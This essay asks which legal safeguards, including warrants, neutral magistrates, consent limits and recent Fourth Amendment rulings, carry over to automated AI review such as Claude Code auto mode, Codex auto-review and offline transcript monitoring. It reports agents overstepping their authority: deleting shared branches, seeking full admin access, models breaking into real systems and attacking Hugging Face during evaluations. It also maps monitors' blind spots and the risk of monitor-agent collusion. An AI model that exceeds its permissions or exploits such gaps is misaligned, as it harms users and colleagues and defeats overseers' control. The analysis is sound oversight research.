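# Which procedural safeguards from legal adjudication transfer to automated AI review

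## How automated review works and how to test a legal analogy

In automated review, an AI model judges an action, transcript, output or account, and its judgment affects what happens next. AI companies use it to supervise agents (AI models that run commands, edit files and send data on someone's behalf) and to police the people who use their products. Courts and administrative agencies have done similar work for centuries and have developed safeguards such as warrants, judges who are not also prosecutors, rules of evidence, hearings, standards of proof and appeals. Some of these safeguards address problems that a model also has when it acts as judge, while others exist because the judge or the accused is human.

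Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, and others are on a server that the team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those whose names fit a pattern and issues a command to delete them. Before the command runs, a second AI model, the reviewer, blocks it because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may have meant only the local copies. The example comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the AI company Anthropic describes a review system it built for its coding agent. Anthropic adapted the example from a log of its incidents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches.

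Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, it may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, it may have been hijacked by hostile text in a file or web page (a prompt injection), or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. The response in all four cases is to block the action, although the differences between them would matter a great deal in a criminal court.

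### Review before an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to stop and ask its user before most commands. Users accepted 93% of these prompts in Anthropic's early figures and 97% by the time of Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which the company reads as a sign that many people were clicking through by reflex. Auto mode puts a model in the user's place. It dates from March 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a research preview. In August it became the default for new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its apps. An action that the agent proposes meets these checks:

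1. Fixed rules settle the easy cases. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. Users can add commands that they always allow or always forbid, though auto mode sets aside any permission so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review, because version control lets the user inspect them afterwards.
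3. Everything else goes to the reviewer: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the machine. A fast filter answers with a single yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter would block the action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it answers. The second answer decides.

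The reviewer follows written instructions, part of which are the same for everybody. Users can edit the rest, which sets out which servers and services to trust, which kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to make. The default list has more than twenty block rules, covering risks such as irreversible data loss, leaks, weakened security settings and bypassing checks on shared systems. The reviewer considers the block rules first, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside destination, which the user cannot authorise while auto mode is on.

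Agents often delegate part of a job to another agent, called a subagent. The first agent's instruction appears to the subagent where the user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore runs the reviewer when the agent delegates the task, while it is still clear that the task came from the agent and not the user, and again when the results come back.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a technical boundary within which it may act without asking. It can typically read files, edit inside a designated folder and run local commands there. It must request approval to do anything outside that boundary, such as reaching the network or editing a file elsewhere. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that sends these requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person, without changing the boundary. The reviewer decides whether the action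 should run and gives a rationale. If the reviewer denies the request, Codex must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of automated review inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The remaining 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. These proportions vary with the task and with how restrictive the sandbox is, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in general.

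The seven denials came only from actions that a reviewer examined, and another 9,280 actions were never reviewed. The sandbox boundary settled those, and whoever configured the sandbox set that boundary before the agent started work. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it. Auto mode has a similar gap for edits inside the project folder. Courts also decide only the cases that come before them, and lawyers spend much of their effort on the rules that determine which cases those are.

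Review before an action can also end the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built after its models got into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. The classifier is designed to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

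### Review after the fact

A transcript records most of what an agent says and does, along with what the user asked and what the agent received back. A company can have a model read these transcripts later. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a process in which monitor models flag suspicious activity, later filters may discard some of the flags, and human reviewers judge the rest and decide how to respond. A flag is a preliminary finding that something needs a closer look, not a judgment that anything was wrong.

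In its alignment risk update of April 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic they read. A second stage threw out 95% of the flags from one of the two monitors, and a summarising tool picked out the most worrying of what remained for researchers, who read on the order of 50 agent runs a week. At those rates, roughly 100 of every 10,000 exchanges would be flagged and about five would remain after the second stage.

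*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an Anthropic pipeline of this kind with three stages in series: an automated monitor, a stage that filters and summarises, and a bounded human audit. A harmful case reaches a person only if it gets through every stage. If the monitor catches nine in ten harmful transcripts and the filter keeps eight in ten of those, people will see 72% of the harmful transcripts. Anthropic tested its filter by inserting five transcripts from a staged attack exercise into a day's traffic. Four got through to the next stage, but the sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. Two real incidents, in which an agent inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, may be more telling. The monitor flagged both, but the later stage passed neither on to a researcher, probably because Anthropic had built it to look for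 more serious dangers.

Human reviewers at the end of the process make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to check the tasks it trains its models on. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Some transcripts never enter the pipeline. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls to subagents. OpenAI's monitors did not catch its models' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which the models attacked. Anthropic has since widened its coverage to most internal use of its frontier agents. But developers do not disclose what share of their agents' activity they monitor, so outsiders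 cannot tell how strongly a clean record suggests that the agents behaved well.

OpenAI also reviews its customers' agents after they act. The system described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reads a model's reasoning and actions and checks whether the agent understood its instructions when it handled sensitive data or made destructive changes. The agent keeps working during the review, so it may complete an action before the system flags a concern, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. Depending on how a developer's software connects to the model, the system can either halt a conversation or only send an alert, and it does not cover one major connection route.

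OpenAI tells developers that a flag does not establish that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a policy. Yet a developer has no general way to resume a conversation once the system has stopped it. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, ChatGPT and Codex users can sometimes read the findings and let a paused chat continue, but they cannot resume one that has ended. So a provisional suspicion can end a conversation permanently. Legal systems tend to separate temporary measures from final ones. A court may freeze a bank account on suspicion, but it normally has to hold a fuller hearing before anyone loses the money.

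### Review of people's accounts and content

Models also review what people write and how they use their accounts. Anthropic (2026) published case studies of groups it had observed abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had a model reread old chats for dangerous biological content, and that this review flagged 1,197 transcripts. In these cases the party being judged is a person, who may lose access to a service or be suspected of a crime.

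### Errors and base rates

A reviewer's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Lowering one usually raises the other. Anthropic's fast filter is instructed to err toward blocking, so it stops many harmless commands. The slower stage clears most of those but also lets through a few additional dangerous ones.

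The probability that a flag is correct depends on the reviewer's false positive and false negative rates and on the base rate, the share of all reviewed cases that are in fact harmful. Suppose a reviewer with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% checks a million transcripts. If 10,000 of them are harmful, it correctly flags 9,000 and wrongly flags 9,900, so nearly half of its flags are correct. If only ten are harmful, it correctly flags nine and wrongly flags about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct, even though its error rates are the same.

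Real base rates can be lower still. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, then reviewed those. The search found four incidents, comprising seven runs, and nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic already knew of all four, so finding them again reveals little about what the search might have missed. An earlier and much smaller scan had missed the fourth because Anthropic had failed to include the relevant transcripts.

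Criminal courts seldom face anything like this, because police and prosecutors drop most weak cases before trial. The defendants who reach a judge are therefore a heavily selected group. Many legal safeguards implicitly rely on that selection, but when an automated reviewer reads every transcript, no one has screened out the weak cases first.

### What adjudication is and what its procedures are for

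Adjudication means deciding an individual case by applying rules to facts, with a set procedure for finding those facts. Auto mode fits this description fairly well because it has written rules with exceptions, a record of facts and a fixed order of steps. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller set a stricter requirement in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He thought adjudication was distinctive because the affected party takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Most automated review does not meet this requirement. Neither the agent that tried to delete the branches nor the programmer had a chance to argue for the deletion.

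Legal procedure serves four purposes, which are worth considering separately because a safeguard may contribute a lot to one and nothing to another.

The obvious purpose of procedural safeguards is accuracy. Jeremy Bentham treated correct decisions as the direct goal of procedure, to be weighed against delay, vexation and expense. Cross-examination and appeals exist largely to catch mistakes.

Procedure also limits power. A police officer who needs a judge's permission to search a house cannot search every house in the street, even if that would catch many criminals. American courts often exclude evidence from an unlawful search even when it is reliable, giving up some accuracy to limit police power. Automated review raises the same concern about power, because the company that writes the rules often also builds the agent and runs the reviewer.

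Legal procedure also gives the parties incentives. If someone destroys documents, the court may assume the contents were unfavourable to them, which gives people a reason to keep documents. A model has no career or reputation to protect, but training can shape its behaviour around whatever it encounters there. When Anthropic added an escape detector to some of its training environments, it modified the design to avoid rewarding models for learning to evade the detector.

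The last purpose is respect for the people the system judges. Many people think that an employee facing dismissal should get a hearing even when the outcome is certain, simply because the decision is about them. This reason applies fully when a reviewer bans someone's account, but much less when it blocks a command, because the person affected is then usually a user who wanted a job done.

### The test for transfer

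A legal safeguard transfers to automated review if the failure it counters occurs there and the conditions it relies on hold there. Otherwise a designer has to alter or drop it. Copying a procedure wastes time if models do not have the weakness it targets. It gives a false sense of security if the weakness is real but the remedy depends on something missing, such as an independent judge.

The rule that nobody may judge their own case guards against bias from a stake in the outcome. Automated review faces a similar problem. Trębacz and colleagues explain that training optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The legal rule relies on a judge who is independent of the party. OpenAI gives the decision to a separate model call with a narrower job and no user task to finish, but the reviewer is itself a Codex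 agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reports that a lab with a similar pipeline recognises collusion between monitor and agent as a risk, because both are frontier models built on the same architecture. The reviewer is therefore only partly independent, so the rule needs to be altered to require designers to specify how different the reviewer must be from the agent, as well as keeping the two separate.

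## Searching everyone's records or only those of suspects

Someone has to choose which transcripts a reviewer will read before it can judge them. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its own models without suspecting any particular transcript. British or American police would be acting unlawfully if they searched houses without suspecting a particular house. The rule against such searches goes back to several disputes in the 1760s.

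### Why the law turned against general warrants

A general warrant permits a search without naming a particular person, place or thing, so whoever carries it chooses the target. In April 1763 Lord Halifax, a British secretary of state, issued one for the unnamed writers, printers and publishers of issue 45 of the *North Briton*, a paper that had attacked the King's speech to Parliament. The King's messengers arrested about 49 people and took papers from the house of John Wilkes, the member of Parliament behind the paper. Wilkes sued Robert Wood, the under-secretary who had overseen the search, and won £1,000. In *Wilkes v Wood* (1763) Chief Justice Charles Pratt objected above all to the messengers' freedom to search wherever their suspicions happened to fall.

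The warrant in *Entick v Carrington* (1765) did name its target, the writer John Entick, but it let the messengers take all of his papers. They spent four hours in his house. Pratt, by then Lord Camden, found no statute or precedent giving a secretary of state this power, and he refused to accept the needs of the state as a substitute. He compared the warrant with warrants for stolen goods, which required the owner to swear first that the goods were in a particular place.

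Customs officers in the American colonies had even broader search powers. Their writs of assistance let them enter any building to look for smuggled goods, and a writ stayed in force until six months after the king's death. When George II died, Boston merchants opposed issuing new writs. Their lawyer, James Otis, argued in 1761 that such writs put everyone's liberty in the hands of every petty officer. He lost the case, but his argument remained influential.

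The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, sets conditions for every warrant. Officers must show probable cause, supported under oath, which courts now read as a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also be particular, meaning that it describes where officers may search and what they may take, so that the search goes no further than the probable cause justifies. The amendment does not mention judges, but the Supreme Court normally requires a neutral magistrate, who has no part in the investigation, to decide whether the officers have met these conditions.

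### Searches that need no suspect

American courts also allow some searches without a suspect, and these resemble machine monitoring more closely than a raid on a printer's house does.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant had refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that they needed one, but held that the city could get it under reasonable standards set beforehand for inspecting a whole area, such as the time since the last inspection or the condition of the buildings, without evidence about his particular home. The Court noted that the public had long accepted such inspections and that the inspectors were not looking for evidence of crime. It also doubted that any other method would work, because problems such as faulty wiring can't be seen from the street.

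Whether a checkpoint is lawful depends heavily on its purpose. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Court upheld a sobriety checkpoint that stopped 126 vehicles for about 25 seconds each and led to two arrests. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it struck down a programme of drug checkpoints because the main purpose was ordinary crime control. Police there had stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, more than five times Michigan's arrest rate. The Court had also ruled in *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979) that officers could not pick individual cars at whim for licence checks, although it left room for stopping every car at a roadblock.

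The same reasoning covers searches that serve what courts call special needs, beyond normal law enforcement. In *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995) the Court let a school test its athletes for drugs without suspecting any of them, partly because the results went to a few school officials and not to the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) it ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police, under a policy it had worked out with them. The hospital wanted to get the women into treatment, but the immediate purpose of the tests was to produce evidence, so the hospital needed a warrant or the patients' consent.

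### The geofence case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) dealt with a search that started from a database and had no suspect. A man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, apparently while using a mobile phone. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over data on the phones that had been near a given place at a given time. The search had three steps:

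1. Google gave the police anonymous location data for the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour window.
2. The police cut the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, including movements outside the circle.
3. The police cut the list to three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged with the robbery.

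On June 29, 2026, six justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful and sent that question back to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which must consider whether the warrant showed probable cause and was particular enough at each step. The Court also left open whether the officers relied on the warrant in good faith, which could make the evidence admissible even if the warrant was unlawful.

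Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have gone further. She pointed out in a concurring opinion that the warrant had officers "attempt to narrow down the list" but gave no criteria for doing so. They first asked for the additional data and the account details of all 19 users, and they cut the list only because Google insisted. The data on the final nine still showed three users' trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. Dividing the search into stages gave little protection here because the police themselves chose which users went on to the next stage.

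The government had argued that people who let Google collect their location give up their privacy in it. This argument rests on the third-party doctrine, which the U.S. Supreme Court developed in the 1970s for bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The majority refused to apply the doctrine and compared location records with emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. Commentators disagree about how far the ruling goes. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) describes it as a sharp limit on the doctrine, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes it as a modest extension of a 2018 ruling on phone records. The case did not concern chatbots, but a long conversation about someone's health or marriage seems to deserve no less protection than a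 calendar entry.

### Three searches and whose privacy they affect

The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so a private company may usually search its own servers without a warrant. The reasons behind the rule can still help a company decide what it should do, but they support different conclusions for different searches.

When a company reads the transcripts of its own agents, the agents have no legal right to privacy, but the employees who instructed them and anyone whose data they handled may have privacy interests at stake. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court let a city read the messages on a police officer's work pager because it had a work-related reason (checking whether its monthly limit was too low) and searched no more than it needed to. A company has at least as good a reason to check what its agents did, and gaps in coverage are probably more dangerous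 than excessive reading. But an engineer may have asked an agent to help draft a complaint about a manager, and a monitor built to catch misbehaving agents shouldn't reveal the complaint to that manager.

When a provider scans all its users' conversations, both the users and the people they mention have a direct interest. Someone who asks for advice about a sister's drinking discloses details of the sister's private life as well as their own. *Camara* is the closest precedent, and some of its conditions are met. The provider can set standards in advance, and scanning may be the only way to find someone who is planning an attack and has told nobody else. But such scanning lacks long public acceptance. When OpenAI said in 2025 that it scanned chats and might report threats to the police, Al-Sibai, writing in the online magazine Futurism, described an angry reaction from users.

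Passing a conversation to the police changes the purpose of the search. The user may now face questioning or arrest, and the provider is doing roughly what the hospital in *Ferguson* did. But if the provider acts on its own initiative, the constitutional rule does not apply, because nobody in government ordered the search. The same company finds the suspicious conversation, decides whether it is serious enough to report and sends it to the police, without a magistrate seeing the evidence first.

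### What terms of service settle

Users accept terms that say the company may monitor them, which gives them notice and gives the company a contractual right to look. This settles part of the matter between the user and the company, but the sister with the drinking problem has not agreed to those terms.

Consenting to a company's access is also different from consenting to the state's. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails even though their contract lets the provider access those emails in some circumstances. The court added that a contract announcing an intention to audit, inspect and monitor messages might change the answer. AI companies now announce something quite close to that in their policies. A different appeals court, in *United States v. Maher* (2024), held that Google's warning that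 it may review content did not remove its users' protection against the government. *Chatrie* supports that view, since the majority gave little weight to users' decision to switch on location tracking. Google had prompted them repeatedly without saying how often it would record them or that the police might get the data.

Terms also change. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven sets of changes between December 2024 and July 2026, some of them trivial. One clarified when the company may share data with third parties. A person who clicked "accept" in 2024 has not made a considered decision about all these changes, and probably did not make one about the original terms.

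### What the companies say they do

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems, including reasoning models, that look for signs of harm in what users write and do. Trained staff with limited access then assess what the systems flag, in the context of the surrounding conversation. The company investigates more serious cases further and notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, it does not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy. A separate policy covers requests from the authorities. OpenAI (2026) says it discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

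Anthropic says that its employees cannot read consumer conversations by default. The exceptions are chats that users agree to share as feedback and chats that designated staff need to see to enforce the usage policy. The rules are stricter for the Mythos class, the company's most capable models. Only a small set of approved reviewers can read a retained conversation, through a controlled path that opens when, for instance, an automated system has flagged it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access, and the company deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the data or must keep it by law.

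Anthropic kept the data for those 30 days because some misuse, such as state espionage, shows up only across many requests. Business customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months after introducing it, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default. By then, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring its frontier models without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

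Published figures suggest that few of the disclosures AI companies make to outside bodies pass through a court. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 75, 224 and 10 in the previous six months. Anthropic received two content requests and 20 for other data in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, or more than 850 for every content request it received. American law requires providers to report this material once they know of it. OpenAI gives no figure for the users it refers to the police over possible violence.

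### A disputed decision not to call the police

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. OpenAI had identified the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Human reviewers looked at the account. The company banned it and considered telling the police but decided not to. The Republic reported that OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it had seen no credible or imminent planning.

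Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity, and that the leadership overruled some who wanted to contact the police. Edelson is a law firm and a critic of OpenAI, so its account is partisan, but it includes the company's argument that referring people too readily can distress a young person when officers turn up unannounced.

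OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canadian ministers that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. O'Leary also disclosed that the killer had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released the killer's name.

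The new rule may well be better, but this one case can't show that. Everyone now knows how it ended, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar conversations led to no harm. The Supreme Court judges a search by what the officers knew when they started, not by what they found. A fair review of the Tumbler Ridge decision would apply the same standard. It would need the conversations as they stood in June 2025 and a sample of other cases that the reviewers closed at about that time.

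Outsiders have had trouble getting even the conversations. When British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share them with the province. The province's privacy commissioner then ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

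Requiring a warrant would not have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the complaint is that OpenAI did too little. Warrants guard against too much intrusion, and a magistrate reviews only the searches that police ask to make, not those they decide against. Looser criteria for reporting users to the police will also lead to pointless police visits to families, and these mistakes will attract less attention because they seldom make the news.

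### Where the analogy holds

The best argument against requiring suspicion first is that many of the harms give no earlier grounds for it. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files has no prior record that would raise suspicion, and a person planning violence may have told only the chatbot. A reviewer allowed to read only suspects' transcripts would miss almost all of these cases, just as a housing inspector who waited for complaints would miss most of the bad wiring.

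A machine can also scan records without anyone reading them. An officer who searches a house sees what is in it, while an automated reviewer can report a single flag and discard the rest. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument for drug-sniffing dogs in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), holding that a sniff during a lawful traffic stop is not a search because it reveals only whether there are illegal drugs. Software that compares images with a list of known child abuse material works in a similar way. But in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), one appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed.

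A language model is less like the dog because it has to process the whole conversation to judge any part of it, and the company can change what it looks for by rewriting a sentence of its instructions. Its flag can also have consequences before a person reads the conversation, as when OpenAI's monitoring stops a customer's agent.

The more serious objection is that low cost removes a practical limit on searches. For most of history the police could not follow everyone, so the law did not need to forbid it. Tracking someone for long was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", in words that the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Chatrie*. Once searching became cheap, demand grew quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police had to justify each of these searches to a magistrate, but a company that scans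 its own records doesn't face even that delay.

When scanning takes little effort, providers tend to extend it to new questions. Suppose a provider scans ten million harmless conversations for one kind of danger and wrongly flags one in 10,000, so that people read 1,000 harmless conversations. If it adds 19 more kinds of danger with the same error rate, people will read up to 20,000, even though each addition looked small. Pratt worried about discretion in choosing which houses to search, and a provider that scans everyone has similar discretion in choosing what to look for.

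The particularity requirement can still apply when a provider scans everyone's conversations. The provider can't name the people it will search, but it can specify what it is looking for and what will happen when it finds it. Probable cause makes little sense as a condition for the machine scan, but it makes good sense as a condition for letting a person read a conversation. The neutral magistrate is the hardest safeguard to copy because the company normally employs everyone involved.

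### A staged design

These points suggest a procedure in which access becomes harder to justify as it becomes more intrusive:

1. Before scanning, the provider writes down the harms it is looking for, how long it will keep the data and who may see the results. Someone other than the team that runs the scan approves any new question.
2. The reviewer scans everything. It reports only a category of concern and the passage that caused it, without the user's name. OpenAI's alerts to developers about their own agents already work partly like this, because OpenAI gives them a category at most and no transcript.
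3. A person may open the flagged passage for a stated reason and the rest of the conversation only if the passage supports it. The user's identity stays hidden until someone needs it in order to act. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that the company already separates chats from user IDs before its staff review them for training.
4. Sending anything to the police is a separate decision with its own criteria, and it normally requires a danger too urgent to wait for a warrant. The provider sends what bears on the danger and keeps the rest.

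The criteria for moving from one stage to the next have to be set before the search starts, or the design will repeat the fault that Jackson saw in the geofence warrant. Google happened to push back in that case, but a provider that runs every stage itself has no outside party to do so.

If a case is worrying but not urgent, the provider can preserve the conversation and leave the police to obtain a warrant if they have grounds from another source. Authorities in the United States can already request preservation. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025 and notes that they do not oblige it to disclose anything.

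Limits on later use matter most for data that the provider collected for safety. *Vernonia* and *Ferguson* together show that a search can be acceptable for one purpose and unacceptable once the results are used for another. A transcript that an employer scanned for agent errors should not be used in the employee's performance review, and a chat opened because of a suspected weapon should not lead to a ban for a minor breach the reviewer happened to notice. Deleting data enforces such limits better than promising to respect them. In 2025 Google moved location histories onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. However, a provider that deletes everything immediately may miss an attack spread over many conversations.

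The law used to rely on the people searched to challenge a search. Wilkes and Entick could sue because they knew that messengers had been through their papers, but a user will usually never find out that a stranger has read their conversation. The log has to provide that check instead, so each entry should record who opened what, on what grounds and what they decided, including decisions to close a case or not to call the police. Someone outside the team must also be able to read the log, whether an auditor, a regulator or, after a delay, the user.

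## Approving one action or a whole class of actions

A magistrate decides whether to issue a warrant before the police act, much as a reviewer can stop a coding agent before it deletes branches. The US Supreme Court explained in *Johnson v. United States* (1948) that a magistrate should make this decision because the officer is engaged in "the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". A coding agent's focus on finishing its task could bias its judgment in a similar way. But an officer who holds a general warrant doesn't need a magistrate's approval for each search, and many users have given their coding agents similar blanket approval for whole classes of actions.

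### Standing permissions

Claude Code lets users write allow-rules, each naming a pattern of commands that run without a prompt. A rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A rule for every command beginning with "python" permits nearly everything, though it looks about as modest, because the python command can run any Python program, including one the agent just wrote to delete or upload files.

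Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five per cent had allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which the company considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. If these are shares of the same group, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote at least one broad one. The share with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

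Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file let Codex start more copies of itself with the checks turned off. People at an AI company presumably know what Python can do, so they more likely acted out of impatience with prompts than out of ignorance.

Like a general warrant, an allow-rule lets whoever holds it choose the target, and it stays in force after the job that prompted it is done. But Lord Halifax's warrants exposed other people's houses to search, while a user who writes an allow-rule mostly gives up their own protection. That makes the rule more like consent to a search, and the law lets people consent to very broad searches of their own property. However, an agent allowed to act freely on one programmer's machine can often reach the team's server too, where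 colleagues who haven't consented keep their work.

Auto mode suspends the broad rules without deleting them from the user's settings file, and they apply again once the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, remain in force during auto mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of dangerous patterns will never be complete. The suspension now affects many more people than it did in the summer, because by November auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

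Narrow rules leave a smaller gap, but a rule may still match the start of a command while the rest does something destructive that the user never considered. Anthropic therefore offers a setting that suspends all shell allow-rules in auto mode, so the reviewer must check nearly every shell command before it runs.

OpenAI relies more on advice. It tells users to prefer precise rules, such as one for a single test command, and warns that broad ones "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard". If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. The advice is sensible, but people who write broad rules because they are tired of prompts seem unlikely to look up how to write better ones.

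A rule that names only a command is precise about the wrong thing. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but the same command aimed at a public repository may leak it. A search warrant names a place and the things to take, and the closest equivalent for an agent would name the target and the effect, such as overwriting one specific branch. Auto mode's reviewer is meant to judge effects. It treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer considers what the program does.

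### How far consent reaches

When no rule settles the matter, the reviewer has to work out from the conversation what the user agreed to. Auto mode does not count the agent's own choices as authorised. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation but hadn't picked that job, which might have belonged to someone else. Similarly, the reviewer should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

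The same problem arises when the agent takes more power than the task needs. An Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

Search law limits a warrant in much the same way. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) gives the example of police with grounds to look for a large stolen television. A warrant that let them search small drawers would be unconstitutional, because the television couldn't fit in them.

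Consent is vaguer, because nobody writes down its limits. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a driver let an officer search his car after the officer said he was looking for drugs. The officer opened a folded paper bag on the floor and found cocaine. The Supreme Court asked what a reasonable person would have understood from the exchange, and concluded that permission to look for drugs in a car covers a bag that might hold them. It added that agreeing to a search of the boot would probably not cover breaking open a locked briefcase inside it. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that consent to search a car does not extend to closed containers inside it and that an officer who wants to open one can ask.

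Auto mode's written rules are closer to Marshall's view. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a shared project's history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. I'd argue that the stricter reading suits agents better than it suits police officers, because under the Court's own reasoning about the briefcase, the damage matters as well as the words.

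Opening a paper bag leaves the bag intact, but a force-push can destroy a colleague's work, and asking first costs a few seconds.

In practice, the reviewer often adopts the broader reading. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated the user's genuine, narrower consent as covering it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, the reviewer treated that as permission to force-push. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its test set held only 52 real dangerous actions, so "most" may well refer to a handful of misses.

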